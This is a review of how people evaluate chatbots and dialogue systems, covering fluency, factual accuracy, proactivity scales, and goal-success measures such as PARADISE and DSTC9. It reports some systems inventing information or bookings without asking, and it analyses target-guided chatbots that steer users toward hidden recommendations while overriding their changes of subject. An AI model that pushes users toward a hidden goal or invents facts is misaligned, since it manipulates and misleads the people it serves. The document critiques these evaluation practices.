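Grammar was slightly worse in the better conversations. Finch and Choi suggest this is because good conversations last longer and cover more topics, which gives the chatbot more chances to make a mistake. People had written the chatbot's replies by hand, so its grammar was nearly perfect throughout. Its consistency was too, averaging between 4.77 and 5.00 at every level of quality. These results don't show whether users mind bad grammar or contradictions, because users saw so little of either.

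### What makes a chatbot engaging or human-like

A stronger test is to change one feature of a chatbot and see which ratings change. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) did this with 28 versions of a chatbot, using personas as in ConvAI2. The versions differed in how often the chatbot repeated itself, how specific its words were, how closely its replies related to the user's last message and how many questions it asked. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each version for six turns and then rated it by answering eight questions.

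The question about fluency was "How naturally did this user speak English?", so it covered more than grammar. Engagingness was how much the worker had enjoyed the conversation, and humanness was whether the other speaker seemed to be a bot or a person. The other five covered repetition, making sense, interest, listening and asking about the worker. These are some of the average scores, from 1 to 4 except for repetition, which goes from 1 to 3:

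| | Avoids repetition | Fluency | Makes sense | Engagingness | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 2.14 | 3.23 | 3.40 | 2.35 | 1.81 |
| Less repetition | 2.89 | 3.66 | 3.68 | 2.89 | 2.50 |
| Less repetition, more specific words | 2.95 | 3.65 | 3.63 | 2.99 | 2.49 |
| Less repetition, more questions | 2.88 | 3.67 | 3.53 | 3.07 | 2.42 |
| Person | 2.90 | 3.66 | 3.84 | 3.31 | 3.40 |

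Reducing repetition made by far the largest difference. In the original chatbot's messages, 47% of two-word sequences had already appeared in its earlier messages, compared with 5% for people. Removing most of this repetition improved the scores for every quality, including fluency. Workers may have found repetition an unnatural way to speak, or they may have liked the new version better overall and so scored it higher on every quality.

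More questions made the chatbot more enjoyable, up to a point. The most engaging version asked a question in about 66% of its messages, while people did so in 29% of theirs. The version that workers considered the best listener did so in about 49%. Even when nearly every message contained a question, only 11.9% of workers said the chatbot asked too many. This is surprising because too many questions was a common complaint in ConvAI2. See and colleagues point out that the workers were told to get to know each other, and that constant questions may be less welcome in real life.

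Making the chatbot use more specific words helped only up to a point. When a user mentioned studying law, the original chatbot answered "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a moderate push towards rarer words, it also asked how long the user had been studying. A stronger push produced nonsense about a "spiritual full time philosophy test". In the full evaluation, the most extreme setting cut fluency to 2.67 and engagingness to 2.40. Generic replies were safer for fluency, as with the seq2seq system in DuConv.

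See and colleagues expected specific words to make the chatbot more interesting, but its rating hardly changed, rising from 2.96 to 3.06 at best. They then showed other workers two conversations side by side and asked which speaker was more interesting. In roughly 300 judgements per comparison, workers chose the version that had scored 3.06 over a less specific one 84.1% of the time, and often gave "more information" as the reason. The researchers suspect that the first group had partly rated the task of exchanging invented hobbies, which limited how interesting the conversations could be.

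Making replies more closely related to the user's last message did not help either. The researchers had read 100 examples and picked a setting that seemed to make the system less likely to ignore the user. Crowdworkers rated the system a slightly worse listener with this setting than without it (3.27 versus 3.37) and said it made less sense. See and colleagues think the crowdworkers minded slightly nonsensical replies more than the researchers did, and minded generic, unrelated ones less.

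The most engaging version of the chatbot scored close to people on enjoyment (3.07 against 3.31) but far below them on humanness (2.42 against 3.40). Reducing repetition raised both scores, while asking more questions and using more specific words raised only enjoyment. By 2019, raters already found the chatbot as fluent as a person, but they could still tell that it was a chatbot.

### Whether fluency still separates systems

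Fluency scores are now almost useless for ranking modern systems in English. In *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024) had three experts from their laboratory judge 100 short dialogues written by GPT-3.5, an already old language model. None of the experts found a fluency fault in any dialogue, so the scores never varied and agreement on fluency could not be calculated. They did find problems with coherence and common sense, and agreed fairly well about them. As in self-chat, no real user took part. *Soda-Eval* came to a similar conclusion with a much larger collection of the same kind, in which fluency and relevance had reached human level but coherence and common sense had not.

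Researchers have responded by using the criterion less. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. Over that period, human evaluations of dialogue became much less likely to measure fluency or informativeness. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to better language models.

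That explanation is convincing for fluency. For informativeness, the problem may be that the old scales no longer work. In a 2025 competition to predict human ratings of open-domain dialogues, part of the Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12), system turns averaged 130 words in the training data and 193 in the test data. Almost any reply of that length contains more than one fact, so nearly all would get full marks under the DuConv guide. A useful scale for such systems would have to measure whether the user needed the information, and perhaps whether there was too much of it.

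*Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) lists the ten criteria that the DSTC12 organisers chose for whole dialogues as empathy, trust, skill, talent, capability, relevance, non-repetition, proactivity, curiosity and overall quality. Fluency is not among them. Elizabeth and colleagues, who entered the competition, used older collections of ratings as extra training data and had to guess which old criterion matched which new one. They treated "topic depth" as talent, "error recovery" as skill and the average of informativeness and coherence as relevance. The scales also differed between the organisers' training and test data. The training data gave a range of 0 to 100 for relevance and proactivity, with most scores between 6 and 10, while scores in the test data ran from 1 to 10.

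Chatbots can still differ in fluency in languages other than English. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) collected nearly 36,000 dialogues between simulated users and eight openly available chatbots in six languages, and used GPT-4.1 to label the chatbots' faults. Several chatbots, particularly smaller ones, did noticeably worse outside English. The Qwen models often wrote German replies that were hard to interpret, and a quick check found Chinese or English words in many of them. Newer models may have fixed this, but an evaluator can't assume so for every language.

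Evaluators who still measure fluency also have to decide what it includes. *MENLO* (2025) uses a five-point fluency scale for 47 languages. Its description of the lowest score covers replies full of mistakes, but also mentions abrupt jumps between topics and a lack of logical flow, which belong under coherence. Because it includes these problems, the scale may still separate modern systems, but a developer could not tell from a low score whether to work on the grammar or the reasoning. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) defines fluency more narrowly. Its instructions, written for a language model as judge, exclude relevance, helpfulness, length and tone. A reply does not lose marks for being too casual, or for being hard to follow because it is technical.

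### Factual accuracy as a separate criterion

The same instructions tell the judge not to penalise false or implausible claims. This is the right choice for a fluency score, since a false sentence can be well written. But evaluators then have to measure truth separately, because coherence and informativeness, as researchers usually define them, do not cover it. A system that invents a film, describes it in detail and never contradicts itself could score full marks on all three criteria.

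Finch and Choi left correctness out of their general list in 2020, when it was reasonable to see it as a concern for a few specialised systems. Correctness is now a general concern because modern chatbots make factual statements about almost any subject, but none of the ten DSTC12 criteria directly covers it. Trust comes closest, but users can easily trust a chatbot that is wrong.

*MEDAL* treats accuracy as its own criterion, with a label for information that is objectively false or contradicts publicly verifiable facts. A separate label covers replies that contradict the chatbot's own earlier statements or don't follow from the conversation. False information was the only fault that gave even the stronger chatbots some trouble, and the best of them produced it in 2.7% of its dialogues. Large and small models differed less on this fault than on most others. The true rates may be higher or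 lower, because GPT-4.1 can miss a false statement or flag a true one.

False information this rare is hard to study with human raters. In an evaluation the size of DuConv's, with 100 dialogues per system, raters would see false information in about three of the best chatbot's dialogues, which is too few to reliably distinguish it from a chatbot that made such errors twice as often.

Raters also need a source to check statements against, since a confident false statement looks just like a true one. In DuConv, each conversation came with its own list of facts, so the raters who counted the facts in a reply could fairly easily have marked which ones matched the list.

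## Proactivity: judging whether the system takes the lead

In the DuConv evaluation, a reply scored a point for proactivity if it introduced a new topic related to the context. Other researchers use the word for very different behaviour, so a system can look proactive in one study and passive in another.

### Four meanings of one word

In its simplest sense, proactivity means introducing a relevant new topic. In *Towards Conversational Recommendation over Multi-Type Dialogs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) scored a reply 2 if it introduced a new topic that suited the context, 1 if it introduced no new topic but used some knowledge, and 0 if the new topic was irrelevant.

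Finch and Choi asked whether the system actively and appropriately moves the conversation between topics. It can do this without introducing a new topic, for example by going back to something the user mentioned earlier.

For target-guided systems, proactivity usually means leading the user towards the hidden target. In *Dialogue Planning via Brownian Bridge Stochastic Process for Goal-directed Proactive Dialogue*, Wang, Lin and Li (2023) told raters the target after the conversation and asked them to score from 0 to 2 how well the system had led the conversation.

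In the newest definition, from *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), a reply is proactive if it addresses a need that the user has implied but not stated. This meaning has little to do with topics.

An invented conversation shows how much these meanings can differ. The chatbot's hidden target is to recommend a photography course. The user writes, "How long does a lasagne need in the oven? It's for my brother's birthday. He found out last month that he can't have dairy." The chatbot answers, "About 45 minutes. Do you have a present for him yet?" The user says no, but adds that the brother has just bought a camera. The chatbot suggests a beginners' photography course nearby. The user says, "Maybe. I need to write the shopping list for the lasagne first." The chatbot replies, "Good luck with the cooking! Shall I book him a place on the course?"

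| Meaning | Question or rule | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing a relevant new topic | 2 for a relevant new topic, 1 for none, 0 for an irrelevant one | 2, 2 and 1 for the three replies, an average of 1.67 |
| Moving between topics | Does the system do this actively and appropriately? (1 to 5) | About 3, because the last reply drags the user away from the shopping list |
| Leading towards a hidden target | How well did the system lead the conversation? (0 to 2) | 2, because it recommends the course in its second reply |
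| Helping with an unstated need | Does the reply address a need the user has only implied? (pass, partial or fail) | Fail, because an ordinary lasagne contains milk and cheese |

Suppose the last reply had been "You'll want a dairy-free cheese, and oat milk works in the white sauce." It would pass under the last rule, and the user would probably find it the most helpful of the three replies. But it would get only a 1 for new topics, and it wouldn't move the conversation toward the target.

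### Proactivity of single replies in DuRecDial

The 0-to-2 rule for new topics comes from DuRecDial, a collection of about 10,000 Chinese conversations between two people. In each, one person led the other from small talk or a question to a recommendation, such as a film or a restaurant. Liu and colleagues built a retrieval system and a generation system that planned the next topic, and compared them with a seq2seq baseline.

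Three people rated fluency, appropriateness, informativeness and proactivity for single replies to a given context. For goal success and coherence, a person held 100 conversations with each system, and three people rated these as wholes. All the scales ran from 0 to 2:

| Average score | Seq2seq | Retrieval | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1.08 | 1.98 | 1.94 |
| Appropriateness | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
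| Informativeness | 0.37 | 1.28 | 1.68 |
| Proactivity | 0.94 | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| Goal success | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Coherence | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

A system that never changed the subject and always used some knowledge would score exactly 1.00 for proactivity. A score near 1, such as the seq2seq system's 0.94, is therefore no sign of initiative, even though it is much higher than that system's 0.23 for appropriateness. If the generation system never brought in an irrelevant topic, its 1.34 means that about a third of its replies introduced a relevant one.

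The scale's three descriptions also did not cover a reply with neither a new topic nor any knowledge. *DuRecDial 2.0* (2021), a later collection in Chinese and English, gives such a reply a 1, but its new wording leaves no clear score for a reply that adds a fact about the current topic.

### From single replies to whole conversations

Wang and colleagues (2023) cite the DuRecDial evaluation as their model, but they rate proactivity over the whole dialogue instead of at each turn. This makes sense for a target-guided system, since a rater can't tell from one reply whether a change of subject leads toward the target.

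The study tested a new conversation planner that treats topics as points on a Brownian bridge, a random path with a fixed start and end, which here runs from the current topic to the target. Three graduate students acted as users, each following an assigned profile of tastes and personal details. The researchers chose 50 targets, with ten topics for each of five actions, such as recommending a film. The students didn't know the target while they talked, and conversations were limited to 12 turns. Afterwards they learned the target and scored proactivity, coherence and goal success. The raters scored appropriateness and informativeness for single replies in 100 sampled dialogues.

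The comparison included DuRecDial's generation system, DialoGPT (a language model trained on conversations, with no planner) and TCP-Dial (an earlier planning system from the same group):

| Average score (0 to 2) | DuRecDial system | DialoGPT | TCP-Dial | New system | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.84 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 0.48 |
| Informativeness | 1.02 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.40 | 0.52 |
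| Proactivity | 0.92 | 1.06 | 1.26 | 1.42 | 0.46 |
| Coherence | 0.92 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.56 |
| Goal success | 0.90 | 1.19 | 1.02 | 1.38 | 0.53 |

Raters agreed least about proactivity, although the differences in kappa are small. They had little guidance, since the published criterion is only whether the system proactively led the dialogue, and the scores 0, 1 and 2 are not defined. It is unclear whether all three students scored the same conversations. If each scored only their own, some of the disagreement came from differences between the conversations rather than between the raters.

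TCP-Dial scored higher than DialoGPT for proactivity but lower for goal success, which suggests that in rating proactivity, the raters did not simply reward systems for reaching the target. In one printed conversation, the DuRecDial system takes the initiative throughout but misses its target, a documentary about martial arts films. It says it wants to talk about films, brings up Jackie Chan and recommends *Rumble in the Bronx* twice.

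The DuRecDial system's proactivity score was 1.34 in 2020, for single replies in Chinese, and 0.92 in 2023, for whole conversations in English, so the lower score doesn't mean that the system got worse or that raters became stricter.

A year later, the same researchers used nearly the same procedure in *Target-constrained Bidirectional Planning for Generation of Target-oriented Proactive Dialogue* (Wang, Lin and Li, 2024) to test a planner that works both forwards from the current topic and backwards from the target. Raters again held conversations on 50 hidden targets, now with up to 15 turns, and scored each conversation from 0 to 2 after learning its target. The new planner had the highest scores for proactivity and goal success. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

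The definition of proactivity had changed, however, and raters now judged whether the system could lead "new actions and topics", where an action might be asking a question, chatting about a film star or making a recommendation. This brought back DuRecDial's emphasis on novelty, so a system that reached the target with few changes of subject could score lower.

### TopDial's side-by-side questions

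A pairwise comparison doesn't require definitions for scores of 0, 1 and 2, but the wording of the question still matters. *Target-oriented Proactive Dialogue Systems with Personalization* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced TopDial, a collection of about 18,000 dialogues written entirely by ChatGPT. One copy of the model played the system, another played the user, and a third decided when the conversation should end.

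To check its quality, the researchers picked 100 targets and took one dialogue for each from TopDial and one from DuRecDial 2.0, whose dialogues people had written. Three graduate students saw each pair side by side, along with the target, but did not know which collection a dialogue came from. They answered these questions:

- **Proactivity:** in which dialogue the system "takes the initiative during the conversation" and also "leads the topic threads toward the target topic".
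- **Coherence:** "Which dialogue is more natural and coherent, like humans?" They also considered whose "dialogue context flows more smoothly".
- **Personalization:** "Which dialogue reflects the user's preferences or personalities more?" They also considered which was "more likely to arouse the user's interest".
- **Target success:** "Which dialogue successfully achieves the target dialogue act on the target topic?"

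TopDial won slightly more often on all four, with kappa between 0.41 and 0.60. The raters compared two sets of finished dialogues and had not taken part in any of them.

The proactivity question combines two judgements, so a rater has no clear answer if one system takes more initiative and the other moves more directly towards the target. It also overlaps with the question about target success. Because the students knew the target from the start, they could recognise each step towards it as progress, even if a user might have found it an unwelcome change of subject.

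A dialogue from TopDial shows the problem. The system's target is the film *Life and Death Plunder*, which it brings up as soon as the user names a favourite adventure film. The user hasn't seen it and changes the subject to music and Aaron Kwok, whom they admire. The system praises Kwok, then returns to the film through its lead actress, Xun Zhou. The user isn't a big fan of hers, but the system says she is outstanding in the film and asks whether they want to try it. The user declines.

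A rater could easily call this system proactive, since it keeps taking the initiative and leading the conversation towards the target. It might score lower on the personalization question, but none of the four questions covers whether the user felt pushed. Nobody could have answered such a question, because ChatGPT also wrote the user's lines. The study did not compare raters who knew the target with raters who didn't, so we can't tell from it how much knowing the target affects the rating.

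### How ProactBench plants an unstated need

If proactivity means noticing a need, an evaluator has to know what the need was. Harfi and colleagues therefore have a language model write a scenario with a hidden goal, an opening request that doesn't mention the goal, and two or three facts that point to it. In one scenario, a shop employee asks for help turning eight weeks of figures for cash errors and waste into a one-page summary. The hidden goal is to prepare for a talk with the manager about taking on more responsibility. The clues are a 15-minute meeting next Wednesday, the employee's weekly notes and an almost spotless record at the till.

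A second model, the planner, schedules the clues, with no more than one main clue per message. It also selects which replies to score, and writes the criteria for a pass, partial credit or a fail before the chatbot answers. A third model turns the plan into natural messages from the user. The chatbot receives only the conversation, so it has no information that its proactivity is being tested.

There are three kinds of test:

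| Test | When | What the chatbot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Turns 1 to 3 | Infer a need from one clue |
| Critical | Turns 4 to 7 | Combine several clues into a new conclusion |
| Recovery | Turns 8 to 10 | Add something useful after the user says the task is done |

Asking about something the user has already mentioned fails, because it shows only that the chatbot read the message. In the lasagne conversation, "Can your brother eat dairy?" would fail, since the user has said he can't. "Does your white sauce use milk?" could pass, because it follows up on a consequence the user hasn't mentioned. General offers of more help always fail.

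In a recovery test, a user had finished the paperwork for an art installation and said they would load the car after work. GPT-5.5 replied with a packing list that included the projector, the extension cord and other items for the installation, and passed. Qwen3.5-397B praised the plan, wished the user luck and offered help if anything changed, and failed.

Harfi and colleagues tested 16 models in April 2026 on 624 such replies from 198 conversations, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. GPT-5.5 passed 68.7% of the emergent tests, 75.4% of the critical tests and 37.2% of the recovery tests. Fourteen of the 16 models passed fewer than 20% of the recovery tests. Newer models may do better, but the gap between the kinds of test is a good reason to report their results separately. A single score, like the one in the earlier benchmark ProactiveEval, would not have shown this gap.

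Although the conversations have up to ten turns, each score is for one reply to a fixed context. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the chatbot's earlier messages, so a model that would have raised a need sooner had no chance to. When the researchers rebuilt 20 of the conversations with GPT-5.5 writing those messages, the overall ranking of 11 models stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### How people checked ProactBench

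In the first of two human checks on the benchmark, crowdworkers scored 60 replies from five models. The raters read the conversation, the clues revealed so far, the reply and the criteria for a pass, partial credit or a fail. The researchers kept 258 ratings from 17 people. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.69 overall and ranged from 0.60 to 0.69 across the kinds of test.

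This is good agreement for such a subtle quality, but the raters had a lot of help, because they knew which details were clues and what a good reply should do with them. The study therefore shows that people can apply the criteria fairly consistently, but not whether they would have noticed the same needs on their own.

For 45 replies with at least three ratings, the majority human verdict matched GPT-5.4's in 29 cases and differed by one step in 13. In the remaining three, people passed a reply that the model had failed. Overall, people passed 25 of the 45 replies, compared with the model's 18. Harfi and colleagues see no systematic bias in this, and with so few replies the difference could be due to chance. They had also removed one rater for agreeing too little with the model, which slightly inflates the measured agreement.

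The second study tested whether people prefer proactive replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered recovery tests twice, once normally and once with the scoring criteria in its instructions. Eight crowdworkers compared the two versions without knowing which was which. In 144 comparisons with a clear preference, they chose the reply written with the criteria 80% of the time. Even when the ordinary reply had passed, they chose the one written with the criteria 70% of the time.

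Harfi and colleagues conclude that users want this kind of help and don't see it as overreach, but the 80% result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The workers had to say which reply was "more helpful and proactive", so someone who found a reply more proactive but less helpful had no good way to answer. They were also reading conversations with simulated users, and unwanted advice is easier to tolerate when it is meant for someone else. The result does support the narrower claim that readers prefer a specific suggestion at the end of a task to a polite goodbye.

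### When proactivity becomes a count of topics

Many evaluations still define proactivity as introducing new topics. In *Incorporating External Knowledge and Goal Guidance for LLM-based Conversational Recommender Systems* (2024), three annotators rated the proactivity of each reply in 100 DuRecDial dialogues from 0 to 2. In *Enhancing Target-Guided Proactive Dialogue Systems via Conversational Scenario Modeling and Intent-Keyword Bridging* (2026), raters compared whole dialogues but still judged whether the system could introduce new "keyword-topics".

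New topics are easier to recognise than good judgement, which probably explains why the definition has lasted. But it favours systems that change topic often. Under the DuRecDial rule, a system that introduces a relevant new topic in each of ten replies averages 2.0, while one that introduces a single topic and explores it for the next nine replies averages 1.1, even if the topic fascinated the user.

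The rule also gives no credit for following the user. In collecting the DuRecDial conversations, Liu and colleagues required the person making recommendations to go along with any new topic the other person raised. A system that does the same introduces no topic of its own, so it scores 1 at most.

A separate coherence rating offers some protection, because a system that jumps between topics should score lower on it. On the main test data in the 2026 keyword study, the new system won 44.7% of the comparisons for proactivity and lost 4.3%. For coherence, it won 36.0% and lost 4.0%, so the raters evidently didn't find its extra topics disruptive. But a conversation can move smoothly between topics without staying on the one the user cares about.

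### Too much initiative

On all these scales, a higher score means more or better initiative, and no score on them indicates too much initiative, so a pushy system can get full marks. In the two planning studies and TopDial, the researchers warn about manipulative uses of such systems and say they don't want to force recommendations on users, but none of their criteria measures whether users felt forced.

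Some evaluations have asked users more directly. See and colleagues gave crowdworkers the option of saying that a chatbot asked too many questions, and Sanders and colleagues asked students whether the charity chatbot had made them feel pressured. Neither question revealed a clear problem, but the crowdworkers had instructions to get to know their partner, and the groups of students were small.

A two-sided scale would show when a system takes too much initiative. Users could rate it from -2 (far too passive) through 0 (about right) to +2 (far too pushy). The chatbot with the photography course might get a +1 or +2 from the person trying to write a shopping list, while a chatbot that only answered the question about the oven might get a -1. On a scale from 0 to 2, the first chatbot would look better than the second.

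Averages on such a scale can mislead. A system that is far too passive in five conversations and far too pushy in five others averages 0, the same as one that is about right in all ten. Researchers would need to report how many ratings fell on each side of 0.

Raters should also score the system's initiative before they learn the target. In both planning studies, participants learned the target before giving any dialogue-level scores. Knowing the target, they might have seen a change of subject that had seemed odd or irritating as a sensible part of a plan. If they rated initiative first and goal success after learning the target, the initiative scores would show how the steering felt to someone who didn't expect it.

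The user's control over the topic needs a separate question, such as "Could you change the subject when you wanted to?" A system might make only one or two suggestions but ignore every attempt by the user to change the subject. In the TopDial dialogue about the film, the user tried to talk about music and the system would not let them.

The right amount of initiative also depends on the rater. Harfi and colleagues point out that attitudes to unsolicited advice vary between languages and cultures, and that their simulated users are all American. They suggest that models should learn when initiative is welcome, which would require data from real users.

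## Goal success: judging whether the conversation reached its goal

Whether a conversation succeeded depends on whose goal counts. People who want a train ticket can say whether they got one, though they may be mistaken. A target-guided system is meant to steer the conversation toward a target hidden from the user. A persuasive system is meant to change what the user thinks or does, and whether it has done so may only become clear after the conversation.

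### PARADISE: weighing success against its cost

A system that checks every detail with the user makes fewer mistakes but takes longer and can be tiresome. In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed a way to weigh success against such drawbacks. They explain it with two spoken train timetable systems and made-up data loosely modelled on real results.

The evaluator first lists the information that the user and the system have to exchange. For a user who wants to travel from Turin to Milan in the evening, the list is:

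| Required information | Correct value |
|---|---|
| Departure city | Turin |
| Arrival city | Milan |
| Time of day | Evening |
| Departure time | 8 p.m. |

The list doesn't specify how the conversation should go. System A confirms each detail with a separate question and takes 23 utterances. System B confirms one detail while asking for the next and takes 10. Both get all four values right, so they are equally successful on this task.

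Next, the evaluator compares the values from many conversations with the correct ones and calculates kappa, the same measure that researchers use for agreement between raters. Over 100 conversations each, system A gets 79.5% of the values right and system B gets 59%. Chance agreement, calculated from how often each value is the correct one, is 7.9%:

- System A: (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777
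- System B: (0.59 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.555

Correcting for chance makes it easier to compare tasks with few possible answers and tasks with many. But pooling all four kinds of information makes chance agreement look very small, as Walker and colleagues acknowledge. The time of day has two possible values, so a guess is right half the time, and System A's 85% accuracy gives a kappa of only 0.70.

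The evaluator then measures the costs, such as the number of utterances and the number of repair utterances, which correct misunderstandings. A corrected misunderstanding adds to the costs but does not lower kappa.

Finally, users rate their satisfaction, and a regression estimates how strongly success and each cost predict the ratings. To make the weights comparable, the evaluator first converts every measure into standard deviations above or below its average. In the example, eight people use each system. The number of utterances drops out of the formula because it largely duplicates the number of repairs (the two have a correlation of 0.91). Success and repairs together account for 92% of the variation in satisfaction:

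performance = 0.40 × success − 0.78 × repairs

| Average for eight users | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Repair utterances | 27 | 10.1 |
| Satisfaction (ratings from 1 to 6) | 2 | 3.5 |
| Success, in standard deviations | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Repairs, in standard deviations | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Performance | −0.44 | 0.44 |

For system A, the calculation is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44. System B scores higher even though it is less successful, because its users spend much less time correcting it. With only 16 users, however, the difference is not significant at the 5% level (p < 0.07).

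The formula predicts how satisfied users will be, which can differ from how well the system served them. With these weights, a user who got only one of the four values right but had no repairs would score about 0.54. A user in the example who got all four right after 36 repair utterances would score −0.82. The first user might well be happier, even though the wrong values could make them miss their train.

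Walker and colleagues warn against applying PARADISE's weights from one system or task to another. They also point out that their success measure gives no extra credit for a better solution, such as an express train instead of a slow one. According to Deriu and colleagues, tests on three real systems (for email, voice dialling and train times) showed that PARADISE could predict users' ratings but not distinguish between groups of users. By the time of the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers mainly used PARADISE as a reference point for newer methods.

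### Success that users report and success that someone checks

Users can easily believe that a conversation succeeded when it didn't. DSTC9, an earlier round of the Dialog System Technology Challenge, measured how often this happens. Crowdworkers tried to achieve a goal from MultiWOZ, a widely used collection of conversations about tourist information, by talking to each system, then marked each conversation as a success or a failure.

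*A Hybrid Task-Oriented Dialog System with Domain and Task Adaptive Pretraining* (2021) explains that the workers had no access to the database, so they could not verify a price or a ticket number. They wrote down the information they received, and the organisers looked it up. A conversation counted as a checked success only if the worker had marked it as a success and the information was in the database.

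*AuGPT* (2021), which presents one of the competing systems, gives these results:

| | Success reported by users | Checked success | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 79.4% | 70.2% | 74.8% |
| AuGPT | 82.6% | 62.0% | 72.3% |
| Baseline | 82.4% | 56.8% | 69.6% |

The system that actually succeeded most often had the lowest rate of user-reported success. About 31% of the baseline's reported successes failed the check, compared with 12% of the winner's. The organisers ranked the systems by the average of their reported and checked success rates, so a system received half a point for each conversation in which the user wrongly believed it.

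An example from AuGPT shows why users miss such errors. The user had booked a train for one person and then asked for a restaurant table. The system assumed the table was also for one and, without asking, announced that the booking was successful. A user with a dinner companion might not discover the problem until they arrived. When experts examined 130 of the system's conversations, the most common error was invented information, which they found 21 times.

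A check against the database also needs a rule for what counts as success. In MultiWOZ, a goal includes requirements, such as a Japanese restaurant in the centre, and requests, such as its phone number. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) counted a conversation with a simulated user as a success only if the system satisfied every requirement and answered every request within 20 turns. One system succeeded with 59% of the goals that covered two subjects, such as a restaurant and a train, but with none of those that covered three. It still met the requirements about half the time in the three-subject conversations, so it was more useful than a success rate of 0% suggests, and it would have received partial credit under PARADISE's kappa.

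In their tests with people, Takanobu and colleagues only asked users whether they had succeeded, and their best system scored 62%. *Joint System-Wise Optimization for Pipeline Goal-Oriented Dialog System* (2021) quotes that figure for a rule-based system. The paper also reports its own test of that system, in which users had to supply the information they had obtained, and the success rate was lower. Its comparison still used the older 62%, which gave the rule-based system a more generous score than its competitors.

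### When the automatic check is wrong

Checking the database doesn't always show whether the conversation reached its goal either. In the customer service study by Zhou and colleagues, the automatic check compared the final state of the database with the expected one. Users chose between five answers, from outright failure to a result that exceeded their expectations. One answer covered tasks that company policy made impossible, where the system had correctly explained this.

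Users judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, compared with 67% of those that passed. They judged the other 33% of passing conversations to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Users were therefore about as likely to report success whether or not the conversation passed the check.

Some of the users were probably right, because a task may have more than one acceptable solution and later audits found faults in the benchmark's tasks and checks. Others had probably missed an error, as in DSTC9. The published figures don't separate these cases, but an expert could by reading each conversation alongside the database.

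Outside raters' scores aren't necessarily a better guide to whether a conversation reached its goal. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 conversations between customer service systems and simulated customers. Forty conversations scored at least 5 on a seven-point satisfaction scale, but 23 of these (57.5%) had failed the customer's task. The failure rate across all 150 was almost the same, at 57.3%, so a high satisfaction rating didn't indicate whether the task had succeeded. Raters' scores for clarity, respect, helpfulness and whether they would return weren't useful guides to success either. The same problem appeared in maths tutoring with real users, where 12 of the 31 conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10 had ended with a wrong answer.

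A language model given the customer's goal and the system's actions was better at recognising success. In a larger set of conversations, 20.0% of those it accepted as successful had failed, compared with 40.2% of the whole set. A second version, given neither, did little better than chance. This suggests that human raters should also have the goal and a record of the system's actions, because without them they can only judge whether the conversation looked successful.

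### Mentioning a target, reaching it and persuading the user to accept it

For a target-guided system, success can mean that it mentioned the target, that it reached the target coherently, or that the user accepted the suggestion.

In an invented conversation, the system's target is to recommend the local maritime museum. The user writes, "My laptop freezes whenever I open a spreadsheet." The system answers, "Try closing your other programs. Have you been to the maritime museum?" The user ignores the question and says, "That worked, thanks. Now I can finish the budget for my dad's visit." The system asks, "What does he enjoy?" The user replies, "Mostly telling stories about his years in the merchant navy." The system recommends the museum, where visitors can climb aboard an old cargo ship. The user says, "He'd have loved that, but he can't manage ladders any more." The system answers, "That's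 a shame. I hope you have a lovely weekend together."

| Meaning of success | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The system mentions the target | Yes, in its first reply |
| The system reaches the target coherently | Yes, but only in its third reply |
| The user accepts the suggestion | No |

An evaluator who counts mentions would record a success after a single reply, even though the question about the museum had nothing to do with the laptop. DuConv's goal scale also relies on mentions, along with the number of facts. In TopDial, evaluators judge success by whether the system performed the target action, such as recommending a film, so a system can succeed even if the user refuses.

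Acceptance is closer to what operators of recommendation systems care about, but it depends on more than the conversation. In the example, the third reply was a thoughtful suggestion that wasn't accepted because of the father's knees. Other users accept a suggestion out of politeness and never act on it. Raters should therefore record all three results separately, along with the turn in which the system first mentioned the target.

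### A model that almost always reached the target

In Li, Li and Kong's study of keywords, *Enhancing Target-Guided Proactive Dialogue Systems via Conversational Scenario Modeling and Intent-Keyword Bridging* (May 2026), human ratings of proactivity and coherence favoured the new system. The study measured goal success automatically, as a failure rate, counting a conversation as failed if the target did not appear in the system's last message.

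Under this rule, the museum conversation would fail because the system ends by wishing the user a lovely weekend. It would have succeeded if the system had replied, "The museum also has a nice café". The rule can thus reward a system for bringing up the target again after the user has said no.

The researchers compared their small system, which they had trained on the DuRecDial collections, with much larger language models that received only written instructions. These are the results for the English data, on targets that could also appear in the training data:

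| | New system | Qwen-32B with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.3 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Failure rate | 19.77% | 3.80% |
| Word overlap with the human reply (0 to 100) | 44.87 | 26.47 |
| Coherence according to a model judge (1 to 5) | 4.41 | 4.91 |

Li, Li and Kong conclude that the large models often reach the target by "abruptly forcing" it, which lowers the dialogue's quality. Their evidence is the low word overlap, which is a poor measure of how natural a reply is. The new system was also trained on conversations from the same collection, which gave it an advantage in matching their wording.

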